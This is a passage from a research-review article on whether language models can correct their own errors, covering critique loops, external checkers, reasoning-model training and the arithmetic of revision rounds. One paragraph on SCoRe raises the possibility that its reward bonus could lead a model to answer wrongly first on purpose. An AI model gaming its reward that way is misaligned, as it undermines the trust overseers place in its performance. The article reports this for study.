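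Stechly and colleagues then removed the feedback. They gave GPT-4 the original question repeatedly, with no record of earlier attempts, until the checker accepted an answer. As the table shows, 15 attempts did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback on graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, though not on the Game of 24. Fresh attempts also take less compute because the prompt does not grow. With 25 of them, GPT-4 solved 42% of the Game of 24 puzzles and 44% of the graphs, more than with any kind of feedback.

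The extra attempts helped only because the checker could pick out a correct one. When the researchers instead took the most common of 15 answers, the scores were 6%, 14%, 42% and 4%, barely different from those for a single answer.

Blocksworld is an exception. GPT-4 reached 60% when told only whether its answer was correct and 87% when told its first faulty move, well above the 68% it reached with 15 fresh attempts. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of criticism matters less than earlier work claimed. Their results support this for three puzzles, but the Blocksworld result shows that a model can make good use of precise, accurate criticism.

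### Loops that bring in outside information

Few sceptics reject critique loops altogether. Stechly and colleagues recommend having the model propose solutions and a reliable outside program test them until one is good enough. For tasks without a single exact checker, they suggest using several partial checkers, each for the criteria it can test.

Two early systems, both from 2023, give the reviser information that was not in the model's weights or the original question. In Self-Debug, by Chen, Lin and colleagues, the model writes a program, a computer runs it, and the results go into the prompt for the next version. If the task comes with unit tests, which specify what the program should return for given inputs, the results show whether the program passes, and the error messages help the model find the fault. CRITIC, by Gou, Shao and colleagues, extends the idea to other tools, such as search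 engines and calculators. The model checks its answer with a tool and bases its critique on what the tool returns.

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared Reflexion with and without outside tools on roughly 100 questions from each of several sets. The table shows accuracy averaged over several models. MATH is a collection of competition problems.

| Questions | Direct prompt | Reflexion without tools | Reflexion with tools |
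|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 69.5% | 88.0% |
| CommonSenseQA | 80.0% | 63.9% | 82.2% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 67.6% | 89.9% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 65.0% | 81.4% |

This fits the sceptics' view well, although Tie and colleagues note that Reflexion's designers intended it for use with outside feedback, so removing the tools may disadvantage it unfairly. In the same comparison, Self-Refine, which uses no tools, raised accuracy on MATH to 81.8%, which fits the view less well. On GSM8K, Self-Refine reached 91.7%, while ordinary chain of thought reached 92.0%.

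Tools do not guarantee an improvement either. CRITIC lowered accuracy on GSM8K by 9 points in the same tests. A tool helps only if its result is relevant to the error and the model interprets it correctly. Wrong answers can also pass a weak check, as happened when Reflexion relied on tests that GPT-4 had written for its own programs.

With a reliable checker, even a small model can do well. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that GPT-4o-mini, in a loop with an external checker, reached 97% on one set of problems after up to 50 rounds, at a cost of $2.48.

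### Temperature and leading prompts

Liu and colleagues reply that the sceptics' methods caused some of the failures. One issue is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each token. At zero, it always picks the most probable token. They argue that above zero, a critic can call a correct answer "wrong" even when the model gives "right" a higher probability.

The wording of the prompt also matters, because an instruction to "find problems" implies that there are some. In one example, GPT-3.5 was asked where one can find a snake in tall grass, and it correctly chose "field". When prompted to find problems and improve the answer, it noted that snakes also live in forests and switched to "tropical forest". When given a neutral request to verify the answer, it kept "field".

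They tested three sets of prompts at temperature zero on six collections of questions. In the first set, they asked the model to find problems with its answer, as Huang and colleagues had done in some experiments. In the second, they asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect. In the third, they avoided all of these words.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
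|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8% | 69.1% | 73.5% | 75.9% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1% | 80.5% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2% | 56.0% | 55.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8% | 62.1% | 71.8% | 74.8% |

The wording of the prompt clearly matters. A leading prompt lowered GPT-4-Turbo's score by more than 8 points, while a neutral one did not lower it. Huang and colleagues' data support this. When they told GPT-4-Turbo simply to verify its answer and explain, its final score was one question out of 200 lower than its first on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. With the same wording, however, Llama-2 still fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K after two rounds.

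The evidence on temperature is weaker. Liu and colleagues found that higher temperatures hurt GPT-3.5's self-correction but made little difference to GPT-4's. Huang and colleagues had already run GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 at temperature zero, and accuracy still fell after self-correction.

Liu and colleagues have shown that a critique with a neutral prompt usually does no harm, but their results give little reason to use one, since it takes about three times as many calls and the average gains were only between 0.6 and 1.1 points. On CommonSenseQA, GPT-3.5 went from 75.92% to 76.00%, one more right answer out of 1,221. The one large gain was on 100 HotpotQA questions, where GPT-3.5 went from 31% to 47%, but none of the other models improved nearly as much on that set.

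### Telling the critic how to check

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) present a stronger challenge in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, which returns to Blocksworld. Their critic prompt included the rules of the puzzle and a procedure for checking a plan. For each move, the model had to look up the conditions it requires, check whether they held, and write out the resulting arrangement of blocks. It then gave a verdict on the plan. A rejected plan and its critique went into the next planning prompt, for up to ten rounds.

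With this method, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the verdict came from a vote over five critiques. Replacing the critic with an exact checker would have given 91.5%. Accuracy rose from 68.0% to 89.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 42.8% to 64.2% for GPT-4o. On Mystery Blocksworld, where GPT-4 had rejected nearly every correct plan, Gemini's accuracy rose from 22.3% to 37.8% with voting.

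Bohnet and colleagues then removed parts of the critic prompt, using 1,000 somewhat harder Blocksworld problems on which first plans were right about 56% of the time:

| Critic prompt | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| Full instructions, temperature 0 | 79.5% |
| Full instructions, temperature 0.2 | 76.1% |
| Full instructions, temperature 0.5 | 78.2% |
| Without the rules of the puzzle | 74.4% |
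| Without the rules or the three-step procedure | 64.0% |
| Told only to verify the plan with a chain of thought | 57.5% |

Changing the temperature changed the result by at most 3.4 points, while removing the instructions eliminated almost all of the gain. With the last prompt, the loop did barely better than the first plan, much as the sceptics would predict.

These results refute the general claim that a model needs outside information to correct itself, since no program told Gemini whether its plans worked. But the result may depend on the task. Bohnet and colleagues note that a planning puzzle has explicit rules, so a critic can check each move mechanically, which is rarely possible with a question about everyday knowledge. The comparison also favors the loop in one respect, because the critic reasoned through every move while the planner worked from examples. Bohnet and colleagues mention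 chain-of-thought planning only as a possible extension, and did not test how well Gemini would have planned if it had tracked the blocks in the same way while writing its first plan.

Newer models show a similar difference between tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested SAT puzzles, in which a model must assign true or false to each variable to make a formula true. Checking a solution only requires substituting the values. At temperature zero, self-correction raised Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong. On a set of difficult multiple-choice reasoning problems, the same model corrected 12.75% of the answers but changed 13.25% from right to wrong, so its score fell slightly. The paper did not compare self-correction with independent attempts, so some of the gain on SAT could come from trying again.

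### Which negative results hold for reasoning models

Huang and colleagues tested models from 2023, none of which was a reasoning model. Later tests have repeated part of their finding. When Lee and colleagues ran RefineBench without feedback, the proprietary reasoning models' scores changed by anywhere from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 2.6. GPT-5's score rose from 27.5% to 29.1%, and o1's fell from 18.5% to 18.3%.

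RefineBench may understate the improvement because it counts an answer as a success only if the answer meets every checklist item, so a revision that fixes two faults and leaves a third adds nothing to the score. Still, when Lee and colleagues gave models half of the checklist items they had missed, the models fixed those faults and continued to struggle with the others. DeepSeek-R1 also shortened its reasoning by 69.7% after the first turn, and in one case it spent a later turn mostly confirming that its answer was consistent and complete.

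The reasoning models tested in RefineBench did not show the large collapses that Huang and colleagues saw in GPT-3.5 and Llama-2, and some improved. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points on law questions, and Claude Sonnet 4 improved on a 2024 mathematics competition. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100% on the SAT puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rise from 34.2% to 35.4% on expert-level exam questions was not statistically significant.

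The changes may be small partly because reasoning models have already corrected many of their errors before they answer. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that they are much better than other models at correcting their own mistakes within a single text. In a later round, the model would then have fewer errors to find, and it would already have missed the ones that remained.

Stechly and colleagues' finding is harder to assess because there seems to be no published repeat of their self-critique experiment with a reasoning model. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* tested o1 on several of the same kinds of puzzle, but paired it with external checkers. It is therefore unknown whether a reasoning model would still reject nearly all correct graph colourings. It might not, since GPT-4 had lower false-alarm rates when it reasoned before judging.

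## The view that one long chain of thought can contain its own critic

Early critique loops such as Self-Refine were designed for models that wrote a short solution and stopped. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, often including a first solution, a check of that solution and a new attempt. A third view is that this chain of thought already contains drafting, criticism and revision, so an outer loop mostly repeats them. This would help explain the small gains on RefineBench, though the models may instead be poor at finding the remaining errors.

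OpenAI brought the idea to a wide public in September 2024 with its model o1. The announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), says that o1 learned through reinforcement learning on its chain of thought to recognise and correct its mistakes and to try a different approach when the current one isn't working. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. Its accuracy also rose when it had more time to reason.

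The comparison with GPT-4o doesn't show how much of o1's improvement came from self-correction, since o1 may also have made fewer mistakes in the first place. OpenAI showed users only a summary of the reasoning, so outsiders could not count the corrections. Most of the evidence comes from models whose full reasoning is public, especially DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

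### Rewarding the final answer

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe how they trained R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. They started with a base model, which had learned to continue text, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on example solutions. They used a short prompt to instruct the model to write its reasoning before its answer.

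In each training step, the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions. A program gave every response a reward, based on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response followed the required format. It then compared the responses to the same question with one another:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r₁₆)) / std(r₁, …, r₁₆)

rᵢ is the reward for response i, and std is the standard deviation. Training adjusts the weights to make responses with a positive Aᵢ more probable and those with a negative Aᵢ less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right and earn 1, the others earn 0, and the format makes no difference. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right response gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, none is better or worse than average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

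The reward does not directly depend on checking or backtracking. But a response in which the model corrects a mistake and reaches the right answer gets the same reward as one that was right throughout, and a higher reward than one in which the mistake leads to a wrong answer. If checks correct enough answers, training will make them more common. It will also reinforce whatever else the successful responses contain, including unnecessary checks, because the reward for R1-Zero had no penalty for length.

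Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses became much longer. In one response, the model was partway through solving an equation when it wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the beginning. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports in an appendix that ten words associated with reflection, such as "mistake", "verify" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and rose sharply after step 8,000. However, Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum response length to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, and they report that length and accuracy both jumped at that point. The higher limit may explain part of the change.

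The released model, R1, was trained with more guidance. DeepSeek's researchers had people rewrite some of R1-Zero's reasoning in a conversational style, used the results as examples for generating more, and fine-tuned the model on thousands of these texts before further reinforcement learning. They preferred reasoning that included reflection and verification. According to the preprint, R1's vivid style mainly reflects DeepSeek's design choices. Expressions of self-doubt in R1's reasoning are therefore weak evidence that the model developed self-criticism unaided.

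This kind of training also needs answers that a program can check. Guo and colleagues note that a reliable reward is hard to construct for tasks such as writing, and OpenAI found that people did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o on some natural language tasks. This limits the case against outer loops, because Self-Refine's largest gains were on writing tasks, where this kind of training is hardest.

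### Whether training creates the checking

Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word "wait" through the training of open models. They examined 18 cases in which developers had applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model that hardly ever used the word. Accuracy on a set of competition problems rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the 18 cases "wait" still appeared less than once per 20,000 tokens, and other openers such as "hmm" and "hold on" did not replace it. But 13 of 14 models used the word regularly after developers had fine-tuned them on reasoning from other reasoning models or similar sources.

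Reinforcement learning can make the habit more frequent once it exists. OLMo-3, whose developers published the model at every stage, almost never wrote "wait" after its initial training. After a later stage whose data included reasoning traces, it wrote the word about 4 times per 1,000 tokens. Reinforcement learning then raised the rate from about 5 to about 12.

These results suggest that a large gain in accuracy is not enough to show that a model has learned to correct itself. They don't settle what happened in R1-Zero, because it has 671 billion parameters and the models in the 18 cases had at most 32 billion. As Kou and colleagues acknowledge, a model can also check its work without saying so.

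### Training a second attempt with SCoRe

A more direct approach is to train a model to revise, as Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) did with a method called SCoRe in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. The model answers a problem, is told in a fixed instruction that there might be an error, and answers again without writing a separate critique. Rewards during training are based on the answer key, but the model has no access to it when tested.

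The researchers first tried ordinary fine-tuning on examples of corrections. They had Gemini 1.5 Flash answer mathematics problems twice, then built two training sets. One kept the cases in which the second attempt fixed the first. The other paired wrong answers with right answers to the same problem. They also made versions of both sets that included pairs in which both answers were right, to teach the model when to keep its first answer. The last two columns of the table show shares of all problems.

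| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong and right answers paired | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same, plus right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
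| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

Kumar and colleagues identify two reasons why fine-tuning failed. The first is distribution shift. The training examples contained the original model's mistakes, but the trained model made different ones. As training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its own. The second is what they call behavior collapse, in which the model learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little or no change.

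Reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts solves the first problem but not the second. Giving a good answer and leaving it alone can earn as much on the training questions as learning to revise. SCoRe therefore has two stages. In the first, the model earns a reward for a correct second answer, while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. It can then raise its reward only by revising better. In the second stage, both answers earn rewards, and the second also earns a bonus:

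b = α(r₂ − r₁)

The rewards r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive number, ideally above 1. With α = 2, the model gets a bonus of 2 for correcting a wrong answer, a penalty of 2 for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and neither if correctness stays the same. The total reward is higher for a corrected error than for two right answers, which might encourage the model to get the first one wrong. That doesn't seem to have happened on the mathematics problems, where first-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points.

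Revision improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. The share of right answers that stayed right rose from 70% to about 98%, while the share of wrong answers that became right rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. Revision fixed wrong answers more successfully on the HumanEval Python problems, where a second attempt raised the accuracy of another SCoRe-trained model from 52.4% to 64.6%.

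SCoRe is further evidence that a model can revise usefully without outside information at the time of answering, but it is mixed evidence for the third view. Training put the ability to revise into the weights, yet the model still used it in a separate second turn. When Kumar and colleagues trained the model on single answers instead, its score fell from 61.8% at the first attempt to 59.4% when asked to revise, so training a model to answer well evidently doesn't guarantee that it can revise well.

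### Inserting errors into a chain of thought

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can recover from an error without a second turn. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Another model, Llama 3.1 405B, then changed something in that text, such as a decimal place, an operation or a key phrase. The first model continued from the altered text as though it had written it, with no warning or request to check.

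In one problem, a worker earned $10 an hour and 1.2 times that rate for overtime. The altered solution used 1.5 and got an overtime rate of $15. Continuing from that solution, Llama 3.3 70B wrote that the problem gave 1.2, not 1.5, and corrected the rate to $12.

The table shows accuracy with and without an inserted error. R1 and QwQ are reasoning models, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

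| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, error inserted | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, error inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0% | 10.8% | 59.0% | 18.0% |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7% | 9.3% | 45.4% | 14.4% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8% | 12.1% | 57.8% | 25.4% |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2% | 66.4% | 85.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4% | 43.1% | 75.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1% | 41.8% | 85.1% | 54.0% |
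| R1 | 96.4% | 89.3% | 91.9% | 90.0% |

R1 recovered almost completely, and the larger ordinary models recovered often enough to suggest that reasoning training strengthens an ability they already have. Model size also affects recovery, so training alone may not explain R1's lead. QwQ's recovery also depended on the style of the text. Its GSM8K score fell to 24.0% when the altered opening came from another model, apparently because the unfamiliar style did not trigger its usual self-checking.

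The inserted errors may have been unusually easy to catch. Many contradicted the problem statement, which was still in the context, whereas a model's own mistakes were plausible enough for it to write. Silver and colleagues raise this concern, and they could not confirm that every company hosting the models handled the altered openings as intended. They also did not give the same faulty solutions to a separate critic, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outer loop would have caught more errors.

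Kou and colleagues ran a similar test that also measured false alarms. After reinforcement learning, OLMo-3 wrote "wait" within two sentences of 73.7% of inserted errors, up from 47.1%. It also wrote the word after 25.4% of passages with no error, up from 19.9%. The model had become better at distinguishing errors from correct work, but also more likely to write "wait" in either case.

### How often re-checking changes the answer

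A model can recheck its answer many times without changing it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models, located every point at which a solution reached a possible final answer, and compared each answer with the next. More than 90% of the time, the next answer was the same, whether right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of these pairs went from a wrong answer to a right one.

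The reasoning after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. Cutting it short with an automatic stopping rule reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%.

Kang and colleagues counted only what came after a first complete answer, but a model could catch many errors before that point. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (Long, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore also examined checks of intermediate results, using GPT-5 to label each step. About a third of the steps were reflections. In Qwen3-8B's solutions, 40% to 58% of the reflections were re-checks of earlier work, while most of the others reconsidered the approach. Between 85% and 95% of the re-checks found nothing wrong. Suppressing the re-checks that past experience suggested were unnecessary cut token use by up to 20.3% without reducing accuracy.

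The labels may be unreliable. In a small audit by Kou and colleagues, one model judge's labels showed revisions becoming rarer during OLMo-3's training, while human experts found them becoming more common. Kang and colleagues relied less on a model's judgment, since a program checked whether each answer was correct, and their result points the same way.

A high confirmation rate doesn't necessarily mean that checking has failed, though. If a model's first answers are right 80% of the time, even a perfect checker would confirm 80% of them. The gain in accuracy is more informative. If a model is right 70% of the time at first, a gain of 3 points reduces its errors by a tenth. That is a modest but real improvement for a large share of the tokens.

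How useful a "wait" is seems to depend on when it comes in the chain. *Oops, Wait* (2026) reports that uses before the probability of the right answer jumps tend to explore alternatives, while later ones tend to double-check or restate. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives an example with 17 uses of the word. At an early one, the model caught its misreading of the problem. The twelfth came after it had derived and double-checked the answer, and led to another 700 tokens of fruitless work. Kang et al. and Long et al. both found more re-checking on easier problems, where it is presumably least needed.

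Researchers disagree about what it means when a model changes course partway through a chain of thought. d'Aliberti and Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, examined more than a million traces and found that such changes were rare, did not become more common with training and seldom improved accuracy. They interpret them as symptoms of instability. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used probes, small programs that estimate a model's current answer from its internal activity. They found backtracking almost exclusively in responses where that estimate shifted substantially, and conclude that it reflects real uncertainty. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be uncertain and still switch to a wrong answer. *Know When to Stop* (2026) found that a small reasoning model's wrong solutions contained more recalculation and self-contradiction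 than right ones of similar length. Re-checking may do harm, or hard problems may cause both the re-checking and the errors.

Re-checking may help a model more during training than when it answers questions. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two models on solutions cut off after the first answer, the second and so on up to the sixth, using the same total number of training tokens each time. The models trained on the longest solutions scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the difference, and later corrections accounted for 0.3. The researchers suggest that the extra passages expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem.

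### What an outer loop still does differently

In a single chain of thought, the model writes and criticizes in the same context, so a false sentence stays there even after the model rejects it. Many products hide the reasoning and show users only the final answer, but the false sentence can still affect the critic's verdict. Google DeepMind, which developed the mathematics agent Aletheia, reports that a reasoning trace can mislead the model that checks it. An outer loop can avoid this by giving the critic a fresh context without the trace.

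In a single pass, the model that may have made the mistake also decides whether to check its work again, whereas in a loop the designer or another model can decide. Developers can add some outside control to a single pass. Boppana and colleagues stopped the reasoning when their probe indicated that the model had settled on an answer. This cut token use by up to 80% on a set of general knowledge questions and 30% on a harder set of science questions, with similar accuracy.

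Developers also combine long chains with further passes. OpenAI raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% by taking the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% by ranking 1,000 answers with a trained scoring function. R1-Zero's score rose from 77.9% to 86.7% with self-consistency. Additional computation still improved results after long reasoning, though these gains came from independent attempts rather than critique.

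Some current products make it harder to distinguish a chain of thought that criticizes itself from a separate critique step. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in April 2026, can divide a task among as many as 300 sub-agents. Microsoft's Critique feature runs two models in sequence. When the models in such a system are reasoning models, each draft and each critique can itself be a long chain that includes its own checks.

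## Is it easier to find an error than to avoid one?

The three views differ first on what a model gains by reading its finished draft. Advocates of critique loops expect it to find errors it made while writing. Sceptics doubt that a model can judge an answer better than it can produce one. Those who think a long chain of thought already includes criticism can agree that checking is easier than writing, but deny that it needs a separate round.

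### Why checking looks easier

Many problems have solutions that are hard to find but easy to check. There are about 7 × 10²³ ways to color a network of 50 points with three colors, and a program may have to search through many of them to find one in which no two linked points match. To check a finished coloring, it only has to compare the two colors at the ends of each link.

This asymmetry depends on something carrying out the check. A program that goes through a list of links doesn't skip or invent any, but a language model that reads a coloring and writes a verdict may do both, because nothing ensures that it compares the colors at every link. In experiments by Stechly and colleagues, for example, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct coloring. A model does better when its prompt makes it write out each comparison, as Gemini did with Blocksworld plans, but it can still make mistakes in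 those comparisons, just as it can when solving the problem.

Proofs in ordinary language fit the analogy less well. A flawed proof often looks like a sound one with a step left out, and the reader has to decide whether a competent mathematician could fill the gap, which no fixed list of comparisons can settle. Sound external checkers restore the asymmetry, but only for work in a form they can process.

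### The arithmetic of a round

Even a critic that finds errors easily can make a loop worse, because the loop must also leave right answers alone. Let p be the share of answers that are right before a round. The retention rate s is the share of right answers that stay right, and the repair rate r is the share of wrong answers that become right. The accuracy after the round is then

p′ = ps + (1 − p)r

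Subtracting p from both sides gives the change:

p′ − p = (1 − p)r − p(1 − s)

A round of critique and revision improves accuracy only if it corrects more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. This condition is (1 − p)r > p(1 − s), where p is the fraction of initial answers that are right, r is the fraction of wrong answers that the round corrects, and s is the fraction of right answers that stay right.

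If s and r stay the same from round to round, accuracy settles at the point where repairs and losses cancel out. Setting p′ equal to p and solving gives

p* = r / (1 − s + r)

Here are two cases that both start from 70% accuracy:

| | Higher retention and repair | Lower retention and repair |
|---|---|---|
| Retention rate s | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Repair rate r | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Right answers kept, per 100 questions | 66.5 | 59.5 |
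| Wrong answers repaired, per 100 questions | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy after one round | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy after five rounds | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Limit | 0.83 | 0.50 |

A loop in the second column repairs some errors in every round and still ends up no better than a coin toss.

A round raises accuracy when p is below the limit and lowers it when p is above, so the same critic can help a weak generator and harm a strong one. With the rates in the first column, a generator that starts at 90% falls to 88%. At 95% accuracy, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so a round raises accuracy only if the repair rate is more than 19 times the rate at which right answers go wrong.

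When a model revises its answers, keeping the right ones can matter more than fixing the wrong ones. At the rates Kumar and colleagues measured for Gemini 1.5 Flash, repeated revision would move accuracy toward about 24% before training with SCoRe and about 86% after it, mostly because the trained model kept more of its right answers. These figures are only projections, since the researchers trained the model to revise once.

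### A theory of repeated revision

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derive the same relation in other symbols. They call the retention rate the Confidence Level (CL), the repair rate the Critique Score (CS) and the limit Upp, and write α for CL − CS. Accuracy after t rounds is

Accₜ = Upp − αᵗ(Upp − Acc₀)

Each round multiplies the distance from the limit by α, which is 0.70 in both columns of the table, and so closes 30% of the remaining distance. Most of the change, good or bad, therefore comes in the early rounds, much as it did in Self-Refine.

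To test the theory, they ran five rounds of revision with eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on eight sets of questions, including GSM8K and HumanEval. They used the rates measured in a single round to predict the whole accuracy curve. The predictions closely matched the measured accuracy, which approached the predicted limit without passing it. When they changed the starting accuracy, the loop still ended at about the same accuracy, as the formula implies.

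The experiment is weaker evidence about criticism than about revision, because the prompt simply asked the question again without providing a critique. The derivation also assumes that the model sees only its latest answer, whereas Self-Refine supplies the full history. Questions differ in difficulty, so if the early rounds fix the easiest errors, the repair rate on the remaining ones should fall. Yang and colleagues found the rates stable enough to treat as constants in their tests, but acknowledge that real self-correction can be more complicated.

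The formula also takes s and r as given. If a reviser changes only the answers that a critic rejects, the repair rate is the product of two others:

r = d × g

where d is the share of wrong answers that the critic detects and g is the share of those that the reviser then fixes. A critic that detects 40% of the errors, working with a reviser that fixes half of them, gives a repair rate of 20%. A low repair rate can come from either factor, so it matters which one is holding models back.

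### Finding a mistake and fixing it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to correct them. They collected 2,186 chains of thought that PaLM 2, a Google model, wrote for five kinds of puzzle. For four of the puzzles, people without special training marked the first mistake in each chain, and they almost always agreed. A program marked the chains for the fifth.

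Tyen and colleagues asked models to name the first faulty step in a chain of reasoning or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% when it gave a yes-or-no verdict on every step, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 14.8%. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step, its score rose from 65.3% to 90.7% on one puzzle but fell from 67.7% to 10.3% on another. The methods that made more judgments per chain also did worse on chains with no mistake. Tyen and colleagues suggest that every extra judgment is another chance of a false alarm.

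For the second ability, they used the marked locations. A program cut each chain just before its first mistake and had PaLM 2 write that step again, with up to eight tries at producing something different. PaLM 2 then continued to a new answer. As a control, the researchers cut the chains at random places. The table shows how the answers changed:

| Puzzle | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers lost, true location |
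|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Tracking swapped objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |
| Closing brackets in order | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% |

Knowing the location of the mistake clearly helped, but PaLM 2 still left between 56% and 82% of the wrong answers wrong after a retry at exactly the right place, so "can correct" is a generous description. The model also got no explanation of its mistake, so the experiment measured the value of a well-placed second attempt. A good critique might have helped more.

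The effect of revision also depends on starting accuracy. On the object-tracking puzzle, s is 0.933 and r is 0.439, so a model that started at 50% would rise to 68.6%, while one that started at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The 92.8% figure is rough because the retention rate, s, is based on only 45 chains, three of which went wrong.

Tyen and colleagues then simulated critics that located the mistake only some of the time. On most of the puzzles, the share of wrong answers fixed exceeded the share of right answers lost once the critic was right about 60% to 70% of the time, a level GPT-4 did not reach. Today's reasoning models are far stronger than the models of 2023, but *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still struggled to locate errors in students' solutions, even when given a reference solution.

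*CRITICBENCH* (Lin, Gou and colleagues, 2024) directly compared generation, critique and correction, using 17 models and 15 sets of questions. Each model answered the questions and also judged and tried to correct a fixed collection of answers from several models; 48.4% of those answers were right. The critique score in the table combines how many of the wrong answers a model caught with how often its objections were justified. Random guessing would score 50.8.

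| Model | Own answers right | Critique score | Right after correction | Right after correcting only the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74.3% | 86.0 | 70.0% | 74.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.7% | 59.9 | 51.2% | 61.2% |
| Llama 2 70B | 55.5% | 52.5 | 46.9% | 55.4% |

GPT-4 was a good critic, yet it did worse when it corrected the answers in the collection than when it answered from scratch. Even when the researchers used the answer key to give it only the wrong answers to correct, it did hardly any better than with a fresh attempt. The existing answers seem to have misled the models about as much as they helped.

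Whether the models were better at critiquing or answering depended on the task. Their critique scores were higher than their answer accuracy on mathematics and code, but lower on tasks that demand attention to detail, such as counting the objects in a list. The two scores use different scales, so a gap of a few points means little. It is more informative that every model misjudged the given answers to some questions that it could both answer and correct. That should rarely happen if checking were simply an easier version of solving. On many other questions, the model judged the given answer correctly but failed at both answering and correcting, though a yes-or-no judgment can be right by luck.

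### Precision and recall of proof verifiers

A critic that accepts or rejects whole proofs can be too lenient or too strict. Precision is the share of accepted proofs that are correct, and recall is the share of correct proofs that the critic accepts. A recall of 87% means the critic wrongly rejects 13% of the correct proofs.

In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) evaluated Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open reasoning model, as a critic in two tests, taking the majority of five judgments each time. One test used 204 proofs from competitions held in 2025. The other used solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. Half of these solutions reached the right number, so a critic that accepted everything would have a precision of 50%.

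| Prompt | Precision, proofs | Recall, proofs | Precision, final answers | Recall, final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General checking prompt | 18.3% | 99.9% | 58.2% | 74.9% |
| Proof-grading prompt | 22.9% | 100.0% | 60.4% | 67.4% |
| Strict prompt from an olympiad agent | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% |
| Proof-grading prompt, after reinforcement learning | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% |
| Strict prompt, after reinforcement learning | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% |

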